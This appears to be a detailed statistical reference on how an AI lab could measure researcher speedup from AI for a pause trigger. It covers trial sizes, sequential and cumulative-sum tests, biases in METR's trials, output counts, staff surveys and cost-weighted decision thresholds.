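A trial with 80% power misses one real doubling in five. To miss only one in 20, a lab would need 47 people instead of 27, or 424 instead of 242. At 80% power, holding false alarms to 0.5%, the level that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets for novel claims, would take 50 people instead of 27, or about 457 instead of 242.

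### A trigger on AI progress needs fewer people

The last row of the table is for a trigger like Anthropic's, which concerns the pace of AI progress. Suppose labor and experiment compute count equally and better methods supply two thirds of ordinary progress. Progress at 1.5 times its old pace then corresponds to a researcher speedup of about 3x, and progress at twice its old pace to about 6x. These speedups are much further apart than 1.5x and 2x, so about 40 people with one task each would be enough to tell them apart. Fifteen people with 15 tasks each would be enough even with a spread of 1.0.

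The one-task figure is optimistic because it assumes that task times vary equally with and without AI. If speedups differ between people with a spread of 1.0, the AI group's times vary more and the trial needs about 68 people. The tasks would also have to represent a researcher's whole job, which two-hour coding tasks don't. The result also depends on the conversion from researcher speedup to overall progress. If labor's weight were 0.7 instead of 0.5, a 3x researcher speedup would already mean progress at nearly 1.8 times the old pace, and the lab would have sized its trial around the wrong pair of numbers.

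### What limits the size of a trial

Money is a minor obstacle. At the $150 an hour that Becker and colleagues paid, 15 two-hour tasks cost about $4,500 a person, so 27 people would cost about $120,000 and 123 people about $550,000. Up to five hours of overhead would add as much as $750 each. METR's early-2025 trial was cheaper. The team labelled 143 hours of screen recordings, which it puts at 29% of all the hours developers worked, so the total was about 490 hours, or $74,000 in pay.

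Giving each person fewer tasks would reduce the total hours further. With five hours of overhead per person, 27 people doing 15 tasks each would take 945 hours, while 48 people doing four tasks each would take 624 hours and give the same precision. But the 48-person trial needs almost twice as many volunteers, and recruiting them is harder than finding funding.

For the early-2025 trial, 51 developers filled in an interest form. METR picked about 20 who had enough experience with their projects and were able to take part, and 16 ended up in the data. At that rate, a trial of 27 would need about 86 people to express interest, and a trial of 123 would need nearly 400. METR got 57 developers for its next trial by recruiting from a wider range of projects, but it also reports that more developers refused to do half their work without AI. A lab could order its own staff to take part, but it has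 a limited number of researchers.

This limit is slightly offset when a trial includes a large share of the group it is about, because differences between people then add less uncertainty to the estimate. If a lab's trigger concerned a team of 50 researchers, a random sample of 20 of them would give the precision that otherwise takes 27.

Researchers' time is a bigger problem, and it gets worse as AI improves. Suppose AI makes people 6x as fast, and they now take on tasks that take two hours with it and 12 hours without it. A person who did half of 15 such tasks by hand would spend about 90 hours on that half instead of 15. One developer in METR's second trial described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. A company racing its competitors would be reluctant to give up that much of its best people's time, especially when the speedup was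 large enough to matter for a pause.

The lab would lose less work with an uneven split. If each person did 50 tasks over a few months, a random five of them without AI, the task-noise variance per person would be slightly lower than with 15 tasks split evenly, and a trial with 26 people could distinguish 1.5x from 2x. Each person would do five tasks without AI instead of seven or eight, but the lab would have to record the time for all 50.

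Another way around the problem is to give everyone AI and randomize which model they get. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour performance, a 1.8x speedup. Nobody had to work without AI, so recruiting for this design should be easier.

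Comparing each model with the previous one measures only the gain between them, but a trigger defined relative to a time before AI requires the total gain. A lab could multiply the results of successive trials together, but their errors would also accumulate. If four such trials each had a standard error of 0.116, the combined speedup would have a standard error of 0.23, twice as large. To get back to 0.116, each trial would need four times as many people.

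Time is the hardest limit to overcome. Becker and colleagues told developers that the pilot would last one to two months, but it ran until June 2025. Developers did most of the tasks in February and March, before Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came out. A participant who wrote *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* was struck by how much more capable the models had become since February. A trial that spans a model release measures a mixture of old and new tools. *Principles and Guidelines* lists model updates during a study as a threat to its validity and advises pinning the model version. Pinning makes the result easier to interpret, but the lab's researchers may have stopped using that model by the time the result appears.

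A trial sized to measure one average is also far too small to follow a trend. When Becker and colleagues broke their result down by the month work on each task started, the intervals for January and May were too wide to fit on the chart.

### Testing more than once

Researcher speedup changes over time, so the result of a single trial will go out of date. A lab that ran a trial every two months, as often as Davidson wants labs to update their record of software progress, would have 12 results in two years.

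Each test is another chance for a false alarm. If the 12 tests are independent and each has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.975^12, or 26%. False alarms are much more common under looser rules. With a true speedup of 1.5x, the best-estimate rule gives a false alarm in 19% of trials like trial B. A lab that ran one such trial each quarter and paused at the first estimate above 2x would then have a 57% chance of pausing within a year.

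Repeating the test also reduces misses. A single trial B with the best-estimate rule misses a true 3x speedup 11% of the time, and four in a row would all miss it about once in 7,000 attempts. Pausing at the first alarm from a series of tests is much like running one test with a lower cutoff. A cautious lab may want that, but it should choose the lower cutoff deliberately.

These figures assume that each test uses new people. If the same 27 people take part every time, each test repeats the sampling error from having picked them. With a between-person spread of 0.5, that error accounts for 71% of the variance. The results would then agree more than those of independent tests, so a run of high estimates would look like independent confirmation when it partly reflects the same error.

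### Splitting the error budget

The simplest remedy is to choose a false alarm rate for the whole series and divide it among the tests. To keep the total at 5% over 12 tests, each may have a false alarm rate of 0.42%. The 5% limit holds even if the tests are related, because the chance of at least one false alarm is never more than the sum of the tests' separate false alarm rates.

The stricter false-alarm rate moves the cutoff from 1.645 to 2.64 standard errors above the log of the lower speedup. To keep 80% power in each test, the trial has to be about twice as large. Distinguishing a 1.5x speedup from a 2x speedup would take 52 people doing 15 tasks each, or about 475 doing one task each, for each of the 12 tests. At $4,500 a person, running all 12 tests with 15 tasks per person would cost a lab about $2.8 million over two years.

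A lab that can't recruit more people will miss more true doublings of productivity if it keeps false alarms rare. For trial B, a false alarm rate of 0.42% at a true effect of 1.5x requires a cutoff of 3.6x for the estimated effect. Each test would then catch a true doubling only 4% of the time.

The same method works for looking at the results of one trial before it ends, where it adds very little to the number of participants needed. The allowed false alarm rate can be split unevenly between looks. For example, a lab that plans for 28 people with 15 tasks each and a spread of 0.5 could allow a 0.5% false alarm rate at a look halfway through and 4.5% at the end.

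1. After 14 people, the standard error is 0.159. The lab stops and fires the trigger only if the estimate is above 2.26x.
2. Otherwise it continues to 28 people, when the standard error is 0.112, and fires if the estimate is above 1.81x.

The trial stops early about 22% of the time if the true speedup is 2x and 96% of the time if it is 3x. The extra look requires one more participant and would let the lab detect a dangerous speedup with half the work.

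### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald extended this idea to a test that checks the data after every observation. The test keeps a running score, the log of how many times more probable the results so far would be under the higher speedup than under the lower one. Lecture notes from the University of Oxford give the stopping rule, in which α is the false alarm rate and β is the miss rate. The lab stops and fires the trigger if the score rises above log((1 − β)/α), stops without firing if it falls below log(β/(1 − α)), and otherwise tests one more person. For a 5% false alarm rate and a 20% miss rate, the boundaries are 2.77 and −1.56.

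Take 1.5x against 2x again, with 15 tasks per person and a spread of 0.5. The score that each person adds works out as:

0.816 × (that person's estimated log speedup − 0.549)

The 0.549 is the log of 1.73x, which is halfway between 1.5x and 2x on the log scale. The multiplier is the gap between the two logs, 0.288, divided by the variance per person, 0.3525. Anyone who speeds up by more than 1.73x raises the score and anyone below that lowers it. Here is one invented run:

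| Person | Estimated speedup | Score added | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5x | +0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.4x | −0.17 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 3.5x | +0.57 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 2.8x | +0.39 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 4.0x | +0.68 | 1.77 |
| 6 | 2.2x | +0.20 | 1.97 |
| 7 | 5.0x | +0.87 | 2.84 |

The score passes 2.77 at the seventh person, and the trigger fires. A conventional trial would have needed 27 people.

This run was quick because the speedups were high. On average, the test would need about 16 people if the true speedup were 2x and 11 if it were 1.5x, plus a couple more because the score usually overshoots the stopping boundary. According to the Oxford notes, no other sequential test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average. TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)* gives an example with error rates of 0.1%, where the test needs a half to a third as many observations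 as a fixed-size test. The reduction is smaller at the looser error rates used here.

Checking the results repeatedly does not inflate the false alarm rate in this test. As *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test* explains, Wald showed in 1945 that if the lower value is true, the chance that the results ever become more than 1/α times as probable under the higher value as under the lower one is at most α, however many observations come in. A lab worried only about false alarms could therefore check as often as it liked and set off the trigger whenever the results became 20 times as probable under 2x as under 1.5x, which would keep the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%.

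One drawback of using the test as a pause trigger is that the lab has to assume a value for the between-person spread before it sees the data. If it assumed 0.5 and the true spread was 1.0, the score would vary much more than the test allowed for, and the false alarm rate at a true 1.5x would be about 20% instead of 5%. A lab could estimate the spread from a pilot, but small pilots measure it badly.

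The other drawback of testing people one at a time is that it takes much longer, though it needs fewer participants. If each person fits 30 hours of tasks around other work over a month or two, 16 people tested one after another would take well over a year, while 27 people working at the same time would finish in two months. Batches are a sensible compromise. A lab could start 14 people together, check the score, and start another 14 only if the answer was still unclear. This is nearly the same as the trial with one halfway look.

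### Cumulative-sum charts

Wald's test assumes that the true speedup stays the same until the test ends. A lab that tests every two months for years is trying to detect when the speedup changes. Factories have long detected such changes with the cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for monitoring production lines. The chart adds up evidence from successive tests and resets to zero whenever the total turns negative.

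To use it, a lab subtracts 0.549 from the log of each new estimate and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the lab resets it to zero. The lab fires the trigger when the total passes a limit fixed in advance. Suppose the lab repeats trial B every two months with new people and sets the limit at two standard errors, or 0.66. The first four estimates are 1.6x, 2.1x, 1.9x and 2.6x.

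1. The log of 1.6 is 0.47, which is 0.08 below 0.549. The total would be negative, so it stays at 0.
2. The 2.1x result adds 0.19, for a total of 0.19.
3. The 1.9x result adds 0.09, for a total of 0.29.
4. The 2.6x result adds 0.41, for a total of 0.69, and the trigger fires.

The best-estimate rule would have fired at the second test, on an estimate barely above 2x. The chart signaled only after several moderately high results had accumulated. The 1.9x result also added to the chart's evidence of a doubling, but it would have had no effect under the best-estimate rule.

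The table compares ways of repeating trial B. The second column assumes the true speedup stays at 1.5x, and the last two columns assume it has just jumped to 2x or 3x. The chart figures use a standard approximation.

| Rule applied to each trial B | Tests between false alarms | Tests to catch 2x | Tests to catch 3x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-estimate rule | 5 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Chart with a limit of two standard errors | 32 | 5 | 1.7 |
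| Chart with a limit of four standard errors | about 225 | 9 | 2.9 |
| 5% budget split over 12 tests | 240 | 26 | 3.3 |

The stricter chart and the split budget both give very few false alarms, but the chart detects a doubling almost three times as fast because it keeps the evidence from earlier tests. Even so, the chart is slow, because nine tests at two-month intervals take a year and a half.

Larger trials shorten the wait more than any choice of chart. If each test had 27 new people doing 15 tasks each, a chart with a limit of one standard error would give a false alarm about once in 70 tests and would detect a doubling within one or two tests. The lab would need about 160 people a year, so finding volunteers would again be a problem. If it reused the same people, the chart would not average out the error that comes from which people were picked.

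### Delay against accuracy

METR's early-2025 trial took about five months, from the first data in February to publication in July. Its second took about six months, from August 2025 to February 2026. Both trials were long compared with the rate at which AI changes. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's original data, the length of tasks leading models could complete doubled every four months. At that rate, models could complete tasks 2.4 times as long after five months and 2.8 times as long after six.

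Longer tasks don't translate directly into faster researchers, but METR's two trials give a rough idea of how quickly the speedup might grow. The estimated speedup for returning developers rose by a factor of 1.45 between the trials. If the typical tasks in the two trials were about eight months apart, a speedup growing at that rate would go from 1.5x to 2x in six months and from 1.75x to 2x in three.

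A trial that separates a 1.75x speedup from 2x needs 123 people, compared with 27 for one that separates 1.5x from 2x. If recruiting the other 96 people took more than three months, the speedup could rise from 1.75x to 2x in the meantime, so the larger trial's more precise result could be out of date.

A lab can allow for the delay by lowering the cutoff. Becker and colleagues published about four months after most of their tasks were done. At the growth rate above, the speedup would rise by a factor of 1.2 in that time, so a lab that wanted to act at 2x would have to set the trigger at a measured speedup of about 1.66x. The growth rate is very uncertain. The interval for the 1.45 ran from about 1.05 to 2, which gives adjusted triggers from 1.95x down to 1.4x. False alarms also matter less when the speedup is rising steadily, since a trigger that fires at 1.7x is probably only a few months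 early.

Much of METR's delay is avoidable. Thirty hours of tasks is less than a week of full-time work, and METR's trials took months mainly because volunteers fitted the tasks around other commitments. METR has said it may try shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly at higher pay, though its reason is to get people to accept working without AI. A lab could set aside one week for a trial with its own staff, and if it had written the analysis and the cutoff beforehand, it could have an answer a few days after the last task. A one-week trial would exclude tasks longer than a few days, which may matter most for research.

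In a July note, METR (2026) wrote that comparing researchers with and without AI would be ideal, but that it is "very difficult to run an experiment that estimates the effect accurately".

The obvious alternative to a productivity trial is an assessment like METR's 11-week one at Anthropic, which directly addressed the pace of AI progress. According to Lorica, the assessment's estimate of about a doubling ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when they include models from other labs. METR also says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

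The assessment's range is wide enough that a small trial could match its precision. Under the equal-weights conversion, with methods supplying two thirds of ordinary progress, progress of 1.1x to 2.9x corresponds to researcher speedups of 1.3x to 15x, so the top of the range is about 12 times the bottom. The top of Trial B's 95% interval would be only about 3.6 times the bottom, and a lab could run the trial in a week. This comparison favors the trial because it assumes that the conversion is exact and the tasks are typical of research, and because the assessment's range reflects different choices of method while the trial's interval reflects only chance.

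## Errors that a larger sample does not remove

Chance error depends on which people and tasks happen to be in a trial, and it shrinks as the trial grows. Bias shifts the results of every repeat of a trial in the same direction, and it stays the same size however many people take part. A larger sample can even make a biased trial more misleading, because its estimates cluster more tightly around the wrong value. Figures in this section without a cited source were calculated for this reference.

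Suppose AI has made researchers 2x as fast, but they keep the tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, so the trial's estimates center on 1.5x. The table shows how often two of the rules described earlier would fire.

| Standard error | Best-estimate rule fires | Cannot-rule-out rule fires |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 (trial B) | 19% | 86% |
| 0.15 (trial A) | 3% | 52% |
| 0.10 | 0.2% | 18% |

With the same design, cutting the standard error from 0.33 to 0.10 takes about 11 times as many people, and the larger trial almost never detects the doubling. The small trial detects it one time in five, but only by chance. The lab could not see this bias in its own data, because an unbiased trial of a tool with a true speedup of 1.5x would produce the same spread of results.

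### Who and what went missing from METR's trial

In its February 2026 account of its second trial, METR describes several biases of this kind, most of which would make AI look less useful than it is. A growing share of developers said they would not do half their work without AI, even though METR would have paid them for tasks they chose themselves. METR infers that the trial is missing the developers who expect the most from AI. But high expectations are weak evidence of large gains, because the developers in METR's first trial also expected AI to save them time, and it slowed them down. The refusals probably lowered the estimate of AI's benefit, but by less than the developers who refused would have guessed.

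Also, 30% to 50% of the developers who did take part told METR in surveys that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. People expect AI to help most on these tasks, so leaving them out lowers the estimated benefit of AI.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers. On a task that takes two hours with AI and 20 without, the extra 18 hours would have earned a developer $2,700 at the old rate and $900 at the new one. METR concludes from its interviews and surveys that rising expectations of AI were the main cause and the pay cut a lesser one.

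Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Suppose five tasks would take 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours by hand, and AI halves each of them. The geometric mean time is 4 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI, a 2x speedup. If nobody finishes the 16-hour task by hand, the mean by hand drops to 2.8 hours and the measured speedup to 1.4x. Adjusting for the developers' forecasts would remove only part of this error because the forecasts are imprecise.

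Agents that work in parallel cause a different problem. Developers told METR that they often did something unrelated while an agent worked, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Suppose two tasks would take two hours each by hand, and a developer runs two agents side by side and finishes both in an hour. That is a 4x speedup, but if the developer reports an hour for each task, the trial records 2x. METR (2026) found some evidence of how much this might matter in its own staff's use of Claude Code. The person with the largest apparent time savings ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, while the others ran between 1.05 and 1.52.

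Two other problems could push the estimate either way. Some developers said the quality of their finished work depended on whether they had used AI. The trial understated the gain if they used the time AI saved to write more tests and documentation, and overstated it if they accepted worse code. Others said they now attempted different kinds of tasks, ones that suit agents, which can make the time saved look larger than the value gained.

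### How much the missing work could hide

TFD makes a rough correction by assuming that half the tasks and half the developers are missing. It gives the missing tasks the extra speedup that the trial found on tasks developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and it bases the missing developers' speedup on the fastest developer in the trial. The estimated speedup rises from 6% to about 20%, or at most 1.25x. TFD deliberately chose high values, and warns that no such method can truly correct for people missing from the data. The method cannot produce a figure far above the fastest participant's, so it would badly understate the effect if the developers who refused to take part were gaining several times as much.

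Another approach is to calculate the speedup that the missing work would need for the true average to be 2x. The pooled estimate for the 57 developers was 1.07x, a log speedup of 0.068. If half of the relevant work never entered the trial, that half would need a log speedup of (0.693 − 0.5 × 0.068)/0.5 = 1.32, which is 3.7x. If 30% of the work was missing, it would need a speedup of 8.6x.

Participants probably held back a smaller share of the work than that. If 40% of developers each held back a third of their tasks, 13% of the work would be missing, and AI would have to speed up that work by more than 100x on average to hide a doubling. Held-back tasks alone could therefore hardly have hidden a doubling. Developers who refused to take part could have hidden one, if there were many of them and AI made them several times as fast. METR believes that selection affected only a minority of developers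 and tasks, but it did not report how many people declined to take part.

Some of the missing tasks, such as the Cadillac tasks described earlier, arguably should not be in the trial. If a developer attempts a 20-hour job only because AI can do it in two, including it would count 18 hours as saved that nobody would have spent without AI. METR suggests that the mix of tasks in its trials fell somewhere between the work people did before AI and the work they do now.

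### Counting output instead of timing tasks

A lab could count what its researchers produce before and after they adopt AI, which avoids asking anyone to work without it. Companies already keep these records, so the samples can be very large, but some kinds of output can double without research progress doubling.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as the 21.2 in early 2025. A lab that had agreed to pause when this monthly count doubled would have had to pause.

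The estimate of how much of the rise came from AI depends on the method. Adoption was not random, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI. Their baseline model gives 1.72x at April 2026 levels of use. Their preferred model gives 1.46x because it also removes company-wide changes in each month. Their estimates of a single average jump at adoption ranged from 1.14x to 1.42x across statistical methods. More pull requests would not show which method was right.

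He and colleagues found little evidence that developers had gamed the target. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so people were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But the reviewers' load doubled, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, though the researchers say this measure can miss defects and maintenance problems. They treat the count as a proxy for productivity and do not claim to have measured the value of the added code.

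That company wanted its number to go up, whereas a lab facing a pause would want its number to stay below 2x. The lab could keep it there by combining several changes into one pull request, which checks against padding would not catch.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) show in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* how much the choice of measure matters. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code, and matched each new AI user with a similar developer from a year earlier. They estimate that developers who adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. These developers also made 2.8 times as many commits (saved bundles of changes) and 2.5 times as many pull requests, but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published only 1.3 times as many releases (packaged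 versions that users can install). A 2x trigger would therefore fire if it were based on lines of code, commits or pull requests, but not if it were based on projects or releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and releasing software. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it, so extra code adds little without extra review. If the same elasticity applied to AI research, and coding were half the work, Kwa's formula would convert a 10x speedup in coding into about 2x the research output. Unlimited coding speed would give only 2.5x.

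But AI labs may be less constrained than that. Kwa argues that Anthropic's code output could not have risen eightfold if the elasticity were very low, because researchers would have moved most of their time to the tasks that limited their progress. At an elasticity of 0.3, they would have to be coding about 114 times as fast while spending only 3.5% of their time on it, which he finds implausible. His argument assumes that the extra lines are as useful as the old ones. Kwa's analysis of ten developers in METR's first trial found that they wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI.

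Releases are a poor measure of AI research because a lab may try hundreds of ideas for each model it ships. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how much less computing power a lab needs each year to reach a given level of performance. This is much closer to what a pause trigger is meant to detect, and harder to inflate by writing more code. But it cannot show how much of the improvement came from AI.

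### Asking people how much faster they are

Chan and colleagues describe staff surveys as a lighter but less objective version of an experiment. Survey answers can mislead, as participants in METR's 2025 study thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on regardless. Anthropic expected the true figure to be "somewhat lower". It pointed to METR's evidence that developers overestimate their gains, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

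Chance error is a minor problem in a survey of this size. If two-thirds of the answers were between 2x and 8x and followed a bell curve on the log scale, the 95% interval for the median would run from about 3.4x to 4.7x. Bias could move the estimate much further. METR's 2025 participants believed their speedup was 1.25x when it was 0.84x, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, their true speedup was about 2.7x. But the freelancers in the Copilot trial underestimated their speedup by about the same factor, and if Anthropic's staff did too, their true speedup was about 5.9x. Greenblatt's guess was 1.55x.

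Survey respondents may be answering different questions. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, complained that Anthropic had initially published almost nothing about the survey's wording or how long people spent on it. An employee might be estimating how long last week's work would have taken without AI, or how many extra colleagues AI is worth. Either estimate can differ widely from the true researcher speedup, particularly if AI has changed what people work on. In an earlier Anthropic staff survey, respondents said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise.

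METR's survey of 349 technical workers had similar problems, although METR asked about the value of people's work in three different ways. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to do so. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans toward thinking that their answers were more realistic because they knew about the 2025 result, but acknowledges that they may have overcorrected. METR also checked seven people who had claimed gains of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

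METR recommends that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers about the gain across a team, because they may judge it more accurately than individual staff. Greenblatt would rather hear from employees who have thought carefully about what "speedup" means than from a representative sample, and would prefer an outside group to run the survey. Both suggestions could reduce misunderstanding, but employees would still have a conflict of interest if the survey were tied to a pause, because they would know that a high answer might stop their own work.

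### METR's six alternatives

METR's February account lists six ways it plans to study productivity. The sample sizes in the table are for distinguishing a 1.5x speedup from a 2x speedup, and they assume the same error rates as before and a between-person spread of 0.5.

| Approach | Bias it reduces | Main remaining problem | Cost in power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials | Refusals and held-back tasks, if higher pay persuades people to take part | Leaves out long projects | None per task, but tripling the pay on a fixed budget raises the standard error by up to 1.7 times |
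| Observational data | Refusals, because nobody has to give up AI | People choose when to use AI | Large samples, but no random assignment |
| Questionnaires | Refusals to work without AI | People misjudge their own speedup | Small, because responses are cheap |
| Fixed tasks | Held-back tasks | The tasks may not resemble real research | About 242 people with one task each, or 27 with 15 each |
| Tests of AI agents working alone | All the biases that come from human participants | Does not measure how much faster people work | Gives no speedup estimate to compare with 2x |
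| Assigning whole developers to AI or no AI | Held-back tasks | More people refuse or drop out | 72 people instead of 27 |

Fixed tasks lose power mainly when each person does only one. A trial can avoid this by giving each participant several tasks, half of them with AI. The trial in which data scientists reproduced published papers did this and was fairly precise with only five people. But its tasks covered a small part of research, and adding people would not have fixed that. A lab could choose tasks at random from its recent projects, but it would have to exclude staff who had already worked on them.

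Assigning whole developers to AI or no AI lets participants run several agents at once and organize their week however they like, so the trial measures how people really work with AI. The 72 people in the table is based on ordinary working speeds that vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the trial needs about 120 people.

The Copilot experiments with 4,867 developers suggest that the loss of precision can be far larger. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, report a 26% increase in completed tasks with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points. That standard error is about 0.08 on the log scale, almost the same as in METR's first trial, which had 16 developers. The comparison is imperfect because Cui and colleagues counted tasks and METR timed them, but a lab with a few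 hundred researchers should not expect much precision from a design like theirs.

Observational data can overstate time savings, even in a large sample. METR studied 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff. It used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work, then compared this with the time people had actually spent. The apparent time savings ranged from 1.5x to 13x, depending on the person. METR considers these figures soft upper bounds, partly because the transcripts include only work that people chose to give to AI. The model's estimates were also usually higher than human estimates in a check on 34 samples, and analyzing more transcripts would repeat that error.

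METR suggests checking the transcript method against a randomized trial. A lab could run a small trial, compare its result with the transcripts or a staff survey from the same weeks, and use the ratio to correct later readings without asking anyone to give up AI again. The corrected readings could be no more precise than the trial. With a standard error of 0.116, the trial alone would leave an uncertainty of about 25% either way. The lab would also have to assume that the bias stayed the same as the tools changed. That assumption is doubtful for surveys, which erred in opposite directions in the Copilot and METR trials.

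## Deciding when the interval includes the threshold

Even an unbiased trial will often give an interval that runs from below 2x to above it. The lab then has to pause or carry on without knowing whether the true speedup has reached the threshold. The sensible choice depends on how likely a doubling seemed before the trial and how much worse a miss would be than a false alarm, neither of which the trial measures. Calculations in this section without a cited source are this reference's own.

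### What an alarm is worth

Suppose that before running a trial, a lab assigns a 30% probability to AI having no effect on its researchers' speed, 50% to a 1.5x speedup and 20% to a 2x speedup. These prior probabilities might be based on staff surveys, benchmark trends or other labs' trials.

Among 1,000 labs that match these beliefs, 300 have a true speedup of 1x, 500 have 1.5x and 200 have 2x. If each lab runs trial B (30 people with one task each, a standard error of 0.33) and pauses when the estimate is above 2x, the alarm goes off at about 5 of the 1x labs, 96 of the 1.5x labs and 100 of the 2x labs. Only half of these 201 alarms come from labs with a true 2x speedup. If the labs run trial A instead, with a standard error of 0.15, the counts are 0, 14 and 100, and 88% of the alarms are correct.

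The table shows the results for different prior chances of a doubling, with the rest of the probability split between 1x and 1.5x in the same proportions.

| Chance of a doubling before the trial | Alarms that are right, trial B | Alarms that are right, trial A |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 60% |
| 20% | 50% | 88% |
| 50% | 80% | 97% |

Two people can therefore reasonably disagree about the same alarm. After an alarm from trial B, someone who had thought a doubling very unlikely should still doubt it, while someone who had given it even odds should be fairly confident of it.

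The lab learns little from a trial that gives no alarm, because the best-estimate rule misses half of all true 2x speedups regardless of the trial's size. If the chance of a doubling was 20% before the trial, then without an alarm it falls to 13% after trial B and 11% after trial A.

A lab can do better by using the estimate itself. Under Bayes' rule, it multiplies the prior probability of each speedup by how probable the estimate would be if that speedup were true, then divides by the sum of the products. Suppose trial B gives an estimate of 2x. That result is 0.68 times as probable under a true 1.5x as under a true 2x, and 0.11 times as probable under 1x. Using these relative probabilities, the products are 0.20 for 2x, 0.34 for 1.5x and 0.03 for 1x, so the chance of a doubling is 0.20/0.57, or about 35%. The same estimate from trial A would make it 72%.

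### When to act

Let p be the probability, after all the evidence is in, that the speedup has reached 2x. Count the cost of a false alarm as 1 and the cost of a miss as R. If the lab pauses, its expected loss is 1 − p, because the pause was needless with that probability. If it carries on, its expected loss is p × R. Pausing is the cheaper choice when 1 − p is less than p × R, which rearranges to:

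p > 1/(1 + R)

A lab that considers a miss as bad as a false alarm should pause once a doubling is more likely than not. If it considers a miss ten times as bad, it should pause once the probability of a doubling reaches 9%. The table gives the resulting cutoffs for the two invented trials, using the prior probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%.

| Cost of a miss, with a false alarm as 1 | Pause if the chance of a doubling is above | Trial B: pause if the estimate is above | Trial A: pause if the estimate is above |
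|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | 4.15x | 2.07x |
| 1 | 50% | 2.49x | 1.86x |
| 4 | 20% | 1.57x | 1.67x |
| 10 | 9% | 1.22x | 1.55x |

A lab that uses a fixed cutoff of 2x is implicitly assuming how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, and that assumption changes with the size of the trial. In trial B, an estimate of 2x means a 35% chance of a doubling, so a lab that pauses there is acting as if a miss were almost twice as bad as a false alarm. In trial A the chance is 72%, so pausing at the same cutoff implies that a miss is less than half as bad as a false alarm.

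The table also shows that a lab should pause before it has any data if it starts with a 20% probability that the threshold has been crossed and thinks a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. The trial is then useful only if it gives an estimate low enough to let the lab restart.

Researchers usually plan trials for 5% false alarms and 20% misses. Accepting four misses for every false alarm treats a false alarm as four times as serious as a miss, which corresponds to an R of 0.25 and a lab that waits until it is 80% sure. That ratio is only a rule of thumb. In a trial planned this way to separate 1.5x from 2x, with the two equally likely beforehand, an estimate right at the cutoff makes a doubling 73% probable, so pausing there treats a false alarm as about 2.7 times as serious. Either way, the convention puts more weight on avoiding false alarms, which suits a scientist wary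 of announcing a discovery that isn't there but is an odd default for a safety trigger.

R also depends on the response. If missing a doubling is 50 times as bad as a needless two-week delay, the lab should delay once the chance of a doubling reaches 2%. If missing a doubling is only as bad as a needless worldwide halt, a halt is justified only once that chance reaches 50%. The same trial can therefore justify a delay but not a halt, so a lab could list several responses in advance, each with the probability of a doubling that would trigger it.

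### Arguments about the costs

Most of the case for acting early is that R is large. Cotra argues that acceleration compounds, so a lab that misses the threshold will have less time to react at the next test. In the post that derives the tenfold researcher speedup, Cotra also warns that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The extrapolation may be wrong, and there is a precedent for a one-time change of pace. After METR's November assessment, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of running comments, that the slope of the best models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, then stayed roughly constant. However, according to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted METR's details on bottlenecks,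 so outsiders have to take that finding largely on trust.

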